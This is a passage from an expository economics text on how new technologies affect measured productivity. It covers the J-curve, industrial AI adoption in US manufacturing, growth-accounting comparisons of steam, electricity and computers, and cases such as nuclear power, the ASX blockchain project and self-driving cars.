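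Investors may also be too optimistic. The method treats a high share price as evidence that a company owns something valuable, so if a mania inflated share prices, it would count the excess as capital. This is a serious weakness when a technology is new and nobody yet knows whether investors' hopes are justified. The 2002 multiplier of $12 for computers is also imprecise. Its standard error was $4, so the estimate is consistent with values from about $4 to $20.

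Using the J-curve as a forecast is harder, because failed investment causes the same dip. If the new processes in the first table had turned out to be useless, measured TFP would have been 95, 90, 90, 95 and 100 in years 1 to 5, instead of 95, 91, 93, 100 and 106. An observer in year 2 would have had to tell 90 from 91. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune on a dispute over whether the upturn from AI had begun. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, allowed that AI might follow a J-curve, but added that it might not.

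The paper's estimates do not settle this either, because its formula produces a dip whenever uncounted investment grows quickly and an overshoot whenever that growth slows. Finding both in the adjusted figures therefore does not confirm the theory.

Evidence from outside the stock market could refute the claim that heavy users of a technology have higher share prices because of unmeasured investment in training and redesign. Companies' own records might show that they spend much less on these than their share prices imply. Their share prices might collapse while their staff and procedures stay the same, which would suggest that the premium was optimism. Most importantly, companies that invested early might be no more productive than similar ones that waited. As with tests of the hype cycle, researchers would have to choose the date of that comparison in advance.

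### AI in American factories

The best evidence so far on whether adopters do worse at first and then overtake non-adopters comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI that makes predictions or recognises images, such as systems that spot defects or schedule repairs. The surveys predate the spread of generative AI. Adoption was still low, with 22.8% of plants using any AI in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

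Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, equipment, management and other digital technology. This comparison could mislead, because plants that choose AI may differ in ways the researchers could not observe.

They therefore used an indirect comparison. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI used about 8% more of it than plants whose managers did. If the managers' answers were related to productivity only through AI use, the difference in productivity between the two groups would reveal AI's effect. They estimated that the same increase in AI use reduced TFP by 44%. An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues had described the loss as about 60 percentage points, apparently because they had not converted the estimate from logarithms.

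The 44% applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample, and the researchers warn against applying it to others. The estimate may also be biased, because a manager who sees no shortage of AI expertise may not know what the work requires, and may make other mistakes too. The researchers controlled for management practices and found no sign of this bias in two groups of plants where expertise should not have affected AI use, but these checks can't rule it out.

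A third comparison followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms over time and found a more modest result. Firms that took up AI between 2012 and 2017 had TFP about 2% lower than their earlier records would suggest. From 2017 to 2021, those that survived grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per hour. This fits the J-curve, but leaving out the firms that closed makes the result look better than it was, and some of the faster growth may have been recovery from the earlier losses. The data do not show when, or whether, the average adopter gained overall.

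McElheran and colleagues think the dip reflects real disruption as well as mismeasurement. Plants using more AI had more unfinished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut jobs. Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many of them dropped practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with production workers. The researchers estimate that this accounts for about half of the old plants' loss.

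This finding complicates the J-curve. In the simple model, firms give up some output to build new assets and keep the ones they have. In these plants, AI also seems to have displaced older know-how, an asset that no one had counted. The productivity lost with it may not return. Young firms had less of this know-how to lose and did better, especially those trying to expand into new markets.

### Free digital goods and the slowdown after 2004

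Free online services are the usual example of benefits that the statistics miss, but the productivity slowdown is too large for them to explain easily. Syverson calculated that if American labour productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. To account for that gap, free goods would have to be worth that much more to people than they were in 2004.

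He tested the idea in four ways. If the statistics were missing growth from digital goods, measured productivity growth should have slowed most in countries that use or produce the most digital technology. He found no such relationship among about 25 advanced economies.

Syverson then collected estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Most came to less than $150 billion a year. The largest was based on the value of the time people spend online. Syverson updated it with generous assumptions, counting every waking hour outside work and personal care as leisure and valuing it at the average after-tax wage. The result was an increase of about $840 billion since 2004, less than a third of the missing output.

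In his third test, he looked at the industries that make digital products. Their measured output had grown by about $545 billion since 2004, so their unrecorded growth would have had to be about five times as large.

The last test used the fact that every dollar spent on output is also somebody's income. If companies were paying workers to make things they gave away, measured national income should exceed measured national output. Income did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap began in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from profits rather than wages.

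*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) corrected the official figures by using better price estimates for computers, communications equipment and software, and by adding more intangible investment. These corrections raised productivity growth both before and after 2004, but the increase was larger in the earlier period. One reason is that the United States made more of its own equipment then. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so errors in their prices mattered less.

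The J-curve adjustment has the same effect. Uncounted investment was already large in the 1990s, so including it makes the slowdown steeper:

| Growth per year | 1995–2004 | After 2004 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, official | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 points |
| Labour productivity, corrected by Byrne and colleagues | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 points |
| TFP, official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
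| TFP, adjusted by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

The labour productivity figures cover businesses and run to 2014, while the TFP figures run to 2017. The J-curve result also depends on the assumption that uncounted investment per dollar of software stayed constant. If that ratio rose after 2004, the true slowdown would be smaller.

Byrne and colleagues accept that free services are valuable but argue that most of the value lies outside what productivity statistics try to measure, because people produce it with their own leisure time, as they do when they play football with their children. An earlier study they cite put the yearly increase in this value at about $25 billion, or roughly 0.3 percentage points of business output growth. Even if it belonged in the statistics, it would offset only about a sixth of the slowdown. But Americans aged 15 and over spend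 only about 15% of their time working, so if technology is improving leisure faster than work, productivity has become a poorer guide to how well people live.

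## How much steam, electricity and computers added to growth

Official statistics miss some of a new technology's benefits, but economists can still estimate how much of the recorded growth came from it. Nicholas Crafts did this for steam, electricity and computers, using nearly the same method for each. He found that steam had added much less to British growth than people commonly assume, and the comparison led him to doubt that computers had been slow to raise growth.

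### One technology at a time

Crafts borrowed the method that Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, had used for computers. It credits a technology with three contributions to the growth of output per hour:

contribution = s × k + w × a + spillovers

The term s × k is capital deepening, where k is the growth rate of the new kind of capital per hour worked and s is the share of national income that this capital earns. In w × a, a is TFP growth in the industry that produces the technology, and w is that industry's output as a share of GDP. Spillovers are TFP gains that users get beyond the ordinary return on the equipment they bought, for example when one factory owner copies another's better layout.

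Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, made the calculation for stationary steam engines in Britain from 1870 to 1910:

1. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines earned about 2.2% of national income. Capital deepening therefore added 0.022 × 3.9 = 0.09 percentage points a year.
2. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices. If the prices of coal, labour and other inputs do not change, this fall equals TFP growth in supplying steam power, which comes to 1.7% a year.
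3. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower by 1907. A saving of £3.90 on each comes to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years that adds about 0.05 points a year.
4. The total is 0.14 points a year, without spillovers, which Crafts did not try to estimate.

The third step is a social saving, so it is an upper bound on the gain. By Leunig's arithmetic, when a price halves, the true gain could be about 69% of the social saving, which would cut the total to about 0.12 points.

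### Steam and railways

Steam engines matched waterwheels as a source of power in Britain only in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. Crafts gives these figures, with costs in the money of the day:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.40 |
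| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (1910) |

Before 1830, steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. The economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated in 1978 that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower. There were few engines, and many of their owners could have used a waterwheel or an older engine instead.

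Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Early in the nineteenth century, engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, developed high-pressure engines for the tin mines. By the early 1830s these were saving coal worth £84,300 a year. Lancashire mill owners had little reason to adopt them because their coal was cheap, they needed steady power, and the new engines cost more to install. High-pressure engines became profitable in the mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and coal use then fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour. The early signs of steam's later success were therefore visible in the Cornish mines but not in the national figures.

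Shipping took even longer to benefit from steam, because early steamships carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 steamships were economical on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could profitably sail from Britain to California.

Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker peaked between 1850 and 1870, at 0.41 percentage points a year. Railways provided 0.26 points, stationary engines 0.12 and steamships 0.03. Output per worker was growing by a little over 1% a year, so steam accounted for roughly a third of the growth. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's invention and this peak at about 80 years, roughly twice as long as electricity's. From 1870 to 1910 steam's contribution fell to 0.31 points a year because railways added only 0.07, although engines and ships added more than before.

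Railways benefited the economy sooner than steam engines or steamships, partly because investors financed so many of them during and after the railway mania. By 1855 Britain's railway capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP. Yet the historian G. R. Hawke estimated that the social saving from railways in England and Wales in 1850 was £9.7 million, less than 2% of British GDP.

Robert Fogel concluded from his study of American railways that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century". His measure, social saving, counts only the part of a technology's contribution that comes from total factor productivity (TFP). For British railways between 1850 and 1870, that part was 0.14 of the 0.26 percentage points they added to annual growth. Fogel's claim is only that no innovation was indispensable, so a technology could still have been well worth having.

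Crafts left spillovers out of his totals but checked how large they might have been. TFP in cotton textiles grew by about 2% a year from 1830 to 1860, and the industry's output was equal to about 10% of GDP. Crediting steam with all of that growth would add 0.2 percentage points a year to its contribution to GDP growth. Steam was probably responsible for much less, because inventors had designed the textile machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power. Spillovers may have been larger after 1850, when better engines gave a smoother flow of power and helped manufacturers concentrate in cities.

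### Electricity

Electricity added an average of 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth from 1899 to 1929, according to Crafts. Its contribution was 0.98 points a year in 1919–29, which implies only about 0.35 a year in the previous two decades.

Nearly all of the rise in electricity's contribution to growth came from spillovers. Crafts based his spillover figure on David and Wright's estimate that individual electric motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing made up about 30% of GDP, so he counted 0.7 points for the whole economy. Without spillovers, electricity would have added about 0.3 points a year even in the 1920s.

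Crafts assumed that electricity had no spillovers before 1919 and none outside manufacturing, so his figures can't show when spillovers began. The 1919 date is reasonable, since manufacturing TFP surged only after then. But offices and shops may also have reorganised around electricity, and nobody had measured the result.

A later paper, *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017), estimated much smaller spillovers. It repeated David's comparison for more manufacturing industries, using new productivity estimates that allow for better-educated workers, and put spillovers from electric motors at 0.16 points a year in the 1920s. Including TFP growth in making electrical equipment and supplying power, electricity accounted for 0.23 points a year, about 14% of all TFP growth in the private economy. Using the 0.16-point spillover estimate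 in Crafts's earlier calculation would cut electricity's contribution in the 1920s from 0.98 points to about 0.44.

Bakker and colleagues also tested the economist Robert Gordon's claim that a few "great inventions", including electricity and the internal combustion engine, caused the fast American growth of the mid-twentieth century. Under Gordon's classification, which includes shops and wholesalers because they benefited from motor vehicles, these inventions account for about 38% of TFP growth from 1899 to 1941. Without shops and wholesalers, the figure is 21%. Wholesale and retail trade contributed more than any other industry because it made up about 14% of the private economy, although it ranked only 24th of 38 industries for the speed of its TFP growth.

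### Solow's remark

Robert Solow, who pioneered growth accounting in the 1950s, wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity growth had slowed from over 3% a year in the 1960s to about 1% in the 1980s, even as businesses bought computers in large numbers.

Economists proposed many explanations. In 1993 Erik Brynjolfsson listed mismeasurement, slow learning, redistribution from one firm to another, and mismanagement, in which managers bought unprofitable computers because the returns were hard to measure. In 1999 Triplett reviewed eight common explanations.

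Oliner and Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 1994 that computers' small effect on growth was puzzling only because expectations had been unrealistic. Businesses' stock of computer hardware grew by about 17.5% a year in the early 1990s, but it earned only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth. To add 1.5 points at that pace, hardware would have needed to earn more than 8% of income.

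This arithmetic answers Solow only if computers earned the same net return as every other kind of capital, which the method assumes. In 1997 that return was about 4%. Personal computers also lost about 30% of their value a year through depreciation and a further 34% through falling prices, so the method assumes that a $1,000 computer brought in $680 that year. The figure would be the same for a computer left in a cupboard, and the waste would show up as lower TFP. The calculation therefore can't rule out Brynjolfsson's fourth explanation, that managers were wasting money on computers.

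Evidence from individual firms is a better test. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that added computers gained about as much output as a normal return would imply. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large, which fits the idea that firms needed time to reorganise around the machines. Some firms may have bought computers because they were already improving for other reasons. A firm can also gain by taking customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to national output. Still, the study makes it unlikely that large firms were mostly wasting their money on computers in the years when Solow's remark was famous.

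### The surge after 1995

Output per hour in American business grew by 1.6% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by almost 2.7% a year from 1996 to 1999. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of this acceleration to information technology. Firms' growing use of computers, software and telecoms equipment accounted for 0.46 percentage points, and more efficient production of computers and their chips added 0.26.

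Economists disagreed widely about how much computer hardware alone added to output growth. Oliner and Sichel estimated 0.58 percentage points a year for 1996–98. For the same years, Karl Whelan estimated 0.82 and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh 0.36. Much of the difference came from their assumptions about how quickly old computers lose their usefulness and from how broadly they defined the economy. Michael Kiley estimated a contribution of −0.27 points for 1985–98, because he assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work and that the disruption grows with investment. He expected the contribution to turn positive once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that the costs of training, support and upkeep continue long after installation.

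The most important dispute was with Gordon, who argued in 1999 that the whole improvement in the underlying trend in productivity growth came from the factories that made computers, and that using computers had not sped up growth elsewhere. He thought much of the remaining acceleration was temporary, because productivity usually rises faster in a boom. After official statisticians revised the national accounts, Gordon put the improvement in the trend at about 0.5 percentage points, of which computer makers explained 0.3, so his original conclusion no longer held. Oliner and Sichel agreed with him about the computer makers but did not try to separate the trend from the effects of the boom, so their estimate could not show how much of the gain would last.

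Later evidence went mostly against Gordon's early view. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (Stiroh, 2001) described an emerging consensus that both making and using information technology had contributed substantially to the revival. Productivity also kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and for some years after, which a temporary boost from the boom would not explain. However, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign in 2014 that productivity had grown faster after the late 1990s in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily. Where output per worker did rise faster, output fell and employment fell more.

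Electronic commerce, the new activity that most excited investors, contributed little to the surge. Oliner and Sichel used a generous estimate of $135 billion for all electronic commerce in 1999 and assumed that it cut costs by 10%. The saving of $15 billion was about 0.2% of business output, or well under 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Investors were bidding up shares in online shops that same year, as the dot-com boom neared its peak.

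### Why the surge ended

American labour productivity growth fell from 3.26% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.44% in the following decade. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2013 that information technology added 1.50 percentage points a year to this growth from 1995 to 2004 but only 0.64 from 2004 to 2012, slightly less than before 1995. That drop of 0.86 points accounts for a little under half of the slowdown, so growth from other sources must have weakened too.

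When a technology's contribution to growth shrinks, the earlier gains remain. If productivity had grown by 1.44% a year throughout 1995–2004, output per hour would have been about 15% lower at the end of the period than it was. Firms can reorganise a warehouse around computerised stock records only once, so to keep growth high they would have had to find further changes that were just as valuable.

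### The three side by side

The table combines Crafts's estimates, in percentage points of growth a year. "Computers" includes software and telecoms equipment, and its figures come from a 2002 revision by Oliner and Sichel. The 1919–29 electricity row measures growth in output instead of output per hour, so its figure is slightly higher.

| Technology | Period | Capital deepening | TFP in producing it | Spillovers | Total |
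|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | Under 0.01 | 0.01 | Not estimated | 0.01 |
| | 1800–30 | 0.02 | Under 0.01 | Not estimated | 0.02 |
| | 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | Not estimated | 0.20 |
| | 1850–70 | 0.20 | 0.21 | Not estimated | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | Not estimated | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| | 1919–29 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
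| Computers, United States | 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | Not estimated | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | Not estimated | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | Not estimated | 1.79 |

All the totals are gross. Fogel's net measure leaves out capital deepening, because investors could have earned a normal return elsewhere. This greatly narrows the gap between technologies, with steam adding 0.21 percentage points at its peak and computers 0.27 in 1974–90. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, suspects that many economists would put the truth between the gross and net figures. The net figures may be too low because investors could hardly have moved sums as large as those spent on railways into other projects without lowering the returns there, while the gross figures ignore the older equipment that would have stayed in use if the new technology had not replaced it.

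Price indices also complicate the comparison. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine with twice the power at the same price counts as a price cut. Nobody has such an index for steam engines or electric motors. Britain still used traditional methods for computers, and its official figures showed prices falling 7 to 9 points a year more slowly than the American ones. Crafts used this gap to estimate that quality adjustment raises both capital deepening and TFP growth for computers by a little less than 0.1 points a year. Without the adjustment, the gross contribution of computers in 1974–90 would be about 0.5 points, still above steam's highest contribution. On Fogel's net measure it would be about 0.18, slightly below steam's highest, so the ranking of steam and early computers depends on which corrections one accepts.

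### Was too much expected of computers?

Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon. Computers earned too small a share of income in the 1970s and 1980s to transform national growth, yet they still added more to it than steam ever had.

This comparison is a good answer to people who thought computers were failing, but steam sets a low standard. TFP in supplying steam power grew by no more than 3.5% a year in any of Crafts's periods, while TFP in making computers grew by more than 11% a year from 1974 to 1995, so it was reasonable to expect more from computers. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers from the comparison that society has become better at using new technologies. The benefits could equally have come sooner because computers became cheap more quickly.

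Part of Solow's puzzle also remains unexplained. Crafts noted that computers had produced no clear spillovers before the late 1990s, while spillovers made electricity's contribution so large in his estimates for the 1920s. If the smaller estimate by Bakker and colleagues is right, electricity was less exceptional, and the lack of spillovers from computers is less surprising.

Crafts (2021) argued in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the industrial revolution mattered mainly because it brought a new way of inventing things, which sped up technological progress in the long run. None of these calculations can trace such a gain to its source, because growth accounting would record it decades later, as TFP growth in whichever industries used the new inventions.

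## Technologies whose benefits stayed small or never came

Steam, electricity and computers eventually raised growth. Other technologies attracted similar hopes but delivered much less, for different reasons. Sometimes costs never fell, or the science proved harder than its promoters had claimed. Other technologies worked, but the old way of doing the job was nearly as good, or each firm's gain was a rival's loss. More time can solve only some of these problems.

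### Nuclear power: costs that did not fall

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, then a secret programme. *Too Cheap to Meter*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the phrase, finds no evidence for this in his papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the forecast.

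Strauss said he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry immediately disagreed with him. The president of one Ohio utility called the phrase a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, someone would still have to pay for the power station and the wires.

The main problem turned out to be the cost of building nuclear power stations. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least twofold in France. The pattern has continued at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction of two new reactors began in 2009. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the original estimate for the reactors as $14 billion. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution puts the final cost at around $35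 billion and the delay at roughly seven years.

If the owners want a return of 7% a year, recover their money over 40 years and run the reactors 90% of the time, construction would cost customers about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour at a price of $14 billion and about 15 cents at $35 billion. These figures exclude fuel, staff and transmission.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two cost estimates for the same kind of American reactor in 1987. A well-run project cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while a typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98. In their model, rework accounts for 48% of the extra cost, including interest, and low site productivity accounts for 30%. These shares depend on assumptions, such as that workers on the typical project were 25% less productive. But the comparison shows how much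 the cost of one design could vary with how companies built it.

Most successful technologies get cheaper as producers gain experience. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) reports that the price of solar power has fallen by more than 25% each time installed capacity has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by about 94%. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) describes "negative learning" in the nuclear programmes of six countries, including the United States, France and Japan, where later reactors cost more than earlier ones. A solar factory makes the same panel millions of times, whereas each reactor is a large construction project on its own site.

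Costs did not rise everywhere. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable. China kept its regulations steady, standardised its designs and replaced expensive imports with its own components. South Korea also cut its costs.

Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), but they supplied about 9% of the world's electricity, down from around 17% in the mid-1990s. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) cites an industry count of 104 reactor start-ups and 101 closures over two decades. China accounted for 51 of the start-ups and none of the closures, so the rest of the world had a net loss of 48 reactors.

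### Blockchain for business records: an old way that was nearly as good

A blockchain lets several organisations keep one shared record without trusting any of them to run it. Each holds a copy, and their computers check every change before adding it. Blockchains belong to a wider family of systems called distributed ledger technology, which is most useful where nobody is in charge.

The Australian stock exchange, ASX, already ran CHESS, the system that has settled share trades and recorded who owns what since about 1994. In 2016 ASX chose the company Digital Asset to design a replacement using a distributed ledger. It later planned to switch over in April 2021, then moved the date to April 2023. In November 2022 it stopped the project and wrote off A$245–255 million.

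Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) explains why the design struggled. A distributed ledger takes longer to record a change than a single database does, because the change has to pass between several computers. If two trades affect the same investor's shareholding at nearly the same moment, the first to finish succeeds, and the second fails and has to start again because the holding has changed since the second trade began. The designers tried to avoid such clashes by processing trades in batches, but the software limited batch size, and staff might have to repair a batch that failed halfway. In tests, settlement of more than 100,000 transactions failed or ran out of time.

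ASX got little in return for this complexity. It still had the final say on every transaction, so the ledger's main advantage hardly mattered. Accenture rated the quality of the code highly and found that it did the same work as the old system in half as many lines. But the old system also did the job. When ASX paused the project, it described the existing CHESS as secure, stable and performing well, according to Markets Media's *ASX Reassesses CHESS Blockchain Replacement* (2022).

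ASX was slow to admit the problems. In February 2022 it said the project was "progressing well", although its own reports had given the project a red warning status since December. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)*, Markovic (2026) ordered ASX to pay a A$20.5 million penalty.

Blockchain was probably not the only cause of the failure. Accenture also criticised the planning and the relationship between ASX and Digital Asset. ASX has since chosen conventional technology, and that project is also taking a long time. The first part went live in April 2026, and Business News Australia's *ASX agrees to pay $20.5m penalty over misleading statements* reports that the second will cost A$270–320 million and is due in 2029.

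Supporters of blockchain can object that ASX never used it properly. David Ferrall, head of the market infrastructure firm FinClear, told BNN Bloomberg (2022) that ASX had tried to "replicate an existing infrastructure". Factory owners did something similar when they attached electric motors to their old line shafts, and the larger gains came when others redesigned the factory. For blockchain, the equivalent of a redesigned factory would be an industry with no central operator, where rivals need a common record.

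In 2018 IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens, a blockchain for tracking containers. By mid-2019, according to ABI Research, five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it. In 2022 Maersk announced that the platform would close, saying that the technology had worked but the industry-wide cooperation it needed had not come about. Although a blockchain could remove the need to trust one record-keeper, carriers were still reluctant to share a system that a competitor had helped to found.

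### Biotechnology: science that was harder than the promise

Around 2000, many governments, consultants and drug companies expected genetics to transform medicine within a few years. In *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004), Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin found that patents and new drugs had not kept pace with drug companies' research spending. By their count, only 12 genetically engineered proteins and three monoclonal antibodies (lab-made versions of the immune system's proteins) had reached sales of more than $500 million a year. They concluded that biotechnology was spreading gradually, as earlier medical technologies had.

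The new methods made it easier to find possible drugs but did much less to show which ones would work in people. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Suppose a company spends $10 million finding each candidate and $100 million testing it, and one in ten succeeds. Each successful drug then costs $1.1 billion. If finding candidates became free, that cost would fall only to $1 billion, whereas doubling the success rate to two in ten would halve it to $550 million.

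Later evidence at first supported Nightingale and Martin. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. That decline seems to have stopped around 2010, and American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, compared with 18 in 2007. Monoclonal antibodies have become standard treatments for many cancers and immune diseases, and regulators had approved 100 of them by 2021. In 2020 companies used messenger RNA, which carries genetic instructions to cells, to produce Covid-19 vaccines within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence.

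Nightingale and Martin's 2004 paper "The myth of the biotech revolution" was right about how slowly the benefits would arrive, which mattered most to the governments making policy at the time. The word "myth" now looks too strong, but the benefits are uneven. In 2023 regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, for sickle cell disease. Its American list price was $2.2 million per patient, so few people have received it.

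### So-so technologies

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace workers but hardly better or cheaper than the workers they replace. Workers lose the task, and the economy gains almost nothing in return. Their examples include self-checkouts and automated customer service.

Suppose a shop sells $10 million of goods a year, loses 1.5% of that to theft and mistakes, and pays its cashiers $300,000. Self-checkouts halve the cashiers' hours, which saves $150,000, and the machines cost $80,000 a year. In 2018 the criminologist Adrian Beck estimated that shops with 55–60% of transactions going through self-checkouts could expect losses to be 31% higher. That would cost this shop about $47,000, leaving a gain of $23,000, or 0.2% of sales. This calculation leaves out the time customers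 now spend scanning.

Taxes can make firms replace workers with machines that cost more before tax. If an employer pays 30% tax on wages and 5% on equipment, a worker who earns 100 costs 130, and a machine priced at 110 costs 115.5. The firm saves 14.5 by buying the machine, although the job now uses more resources. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that American taxes on labour and equipment differed by roughly this much.

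It is harder to show how common such technologies are. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced American demand for labour by 0.7% a year from 1987 to 2017, while new kinds of work raised it by only half as much. In the previous forty years the two effects had roughly balanced. Because productivity also grew slowly, they suspect that much of the recent automation was so-so, meaning that it replaced workers without raising productivity much. But they infer automation from changes in labour's share of income within industries, and that share can also fall because firms gain market power. A so-so technology may also improve, so the label may not apply to it permanently.

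### Gains that cancel out

Suppose two shops split 100 customers equally and make $10 in profit from each, so each shop earns $500. One spends $100 on a tool for targeting advertisements and wins 20 of its rival's customers. It now earns $600 and the rival earns $300. The rival buys the same tool and wins its customers back, and both shops earn $400. If either shop then gave up the tool while the other kept it, its profit would fall to $300.

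A study of the first shop would have found an excellent return, since its profit rose by $100 even after the $100 it spent. Success stories from early adopters can't show whether a technology of this kind benefits the economy, because that depends on the total for the whole industry. When the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, cigarette companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose.

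Some advertising tells people about products they would like, so high-speed trading is a cleaner example of spending that cancels out. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two nearly identical investments, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices drifted apart, the fastest trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. These gaps typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily to take the same money from each other sooner. One company reportedly spent $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

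Electronic trading as a whole made it cheaper to buy shares. But the race to cut the last few thousandths of a second from trading times was wasteful, and would not have become useful with more time.

### Self-driving cars: late rather than lost

In the mid-2010s many executives expected self-driving cars within about five years.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride in one within five years | Google's sister company Waymo offered some rides with a safety driver from 2017, and opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
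| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | It did not |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels or pedals will carry passengers by 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company Ford had funded, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | Nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 had a human driver |

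A car that drives well for an afternoon reveals little about rare dangers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND showed how little in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

exp(−1.09 × n / 100 million)

A company would need its self-driving cars to travel about 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they were safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

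By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that the cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu had reported 250,000 driverless rides a week the previous autumn.

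Driverless taxi services work, but they are still small. Waymo's cars drove about 70 million miles without a human driver between early 2025 and September of that year. Americans drove more than two trillion miles over the same months, about 30,000 times as many. Any effect on the national economy is still to come and may never arrive.

Many companies that invested early in self-driving cars will not benefit. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its self-driving business, Cruise, and stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Sceptics also dismissed the technology too soon. *The Allure of General Purpose Technologies*, published by Mind Matters in early 2024, cites a newspaper article that listed self-driving cars as a failure, alongside blockchain and the metaverse, although Waymo was already carrying paying passengers.

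### Why slow successes prove little

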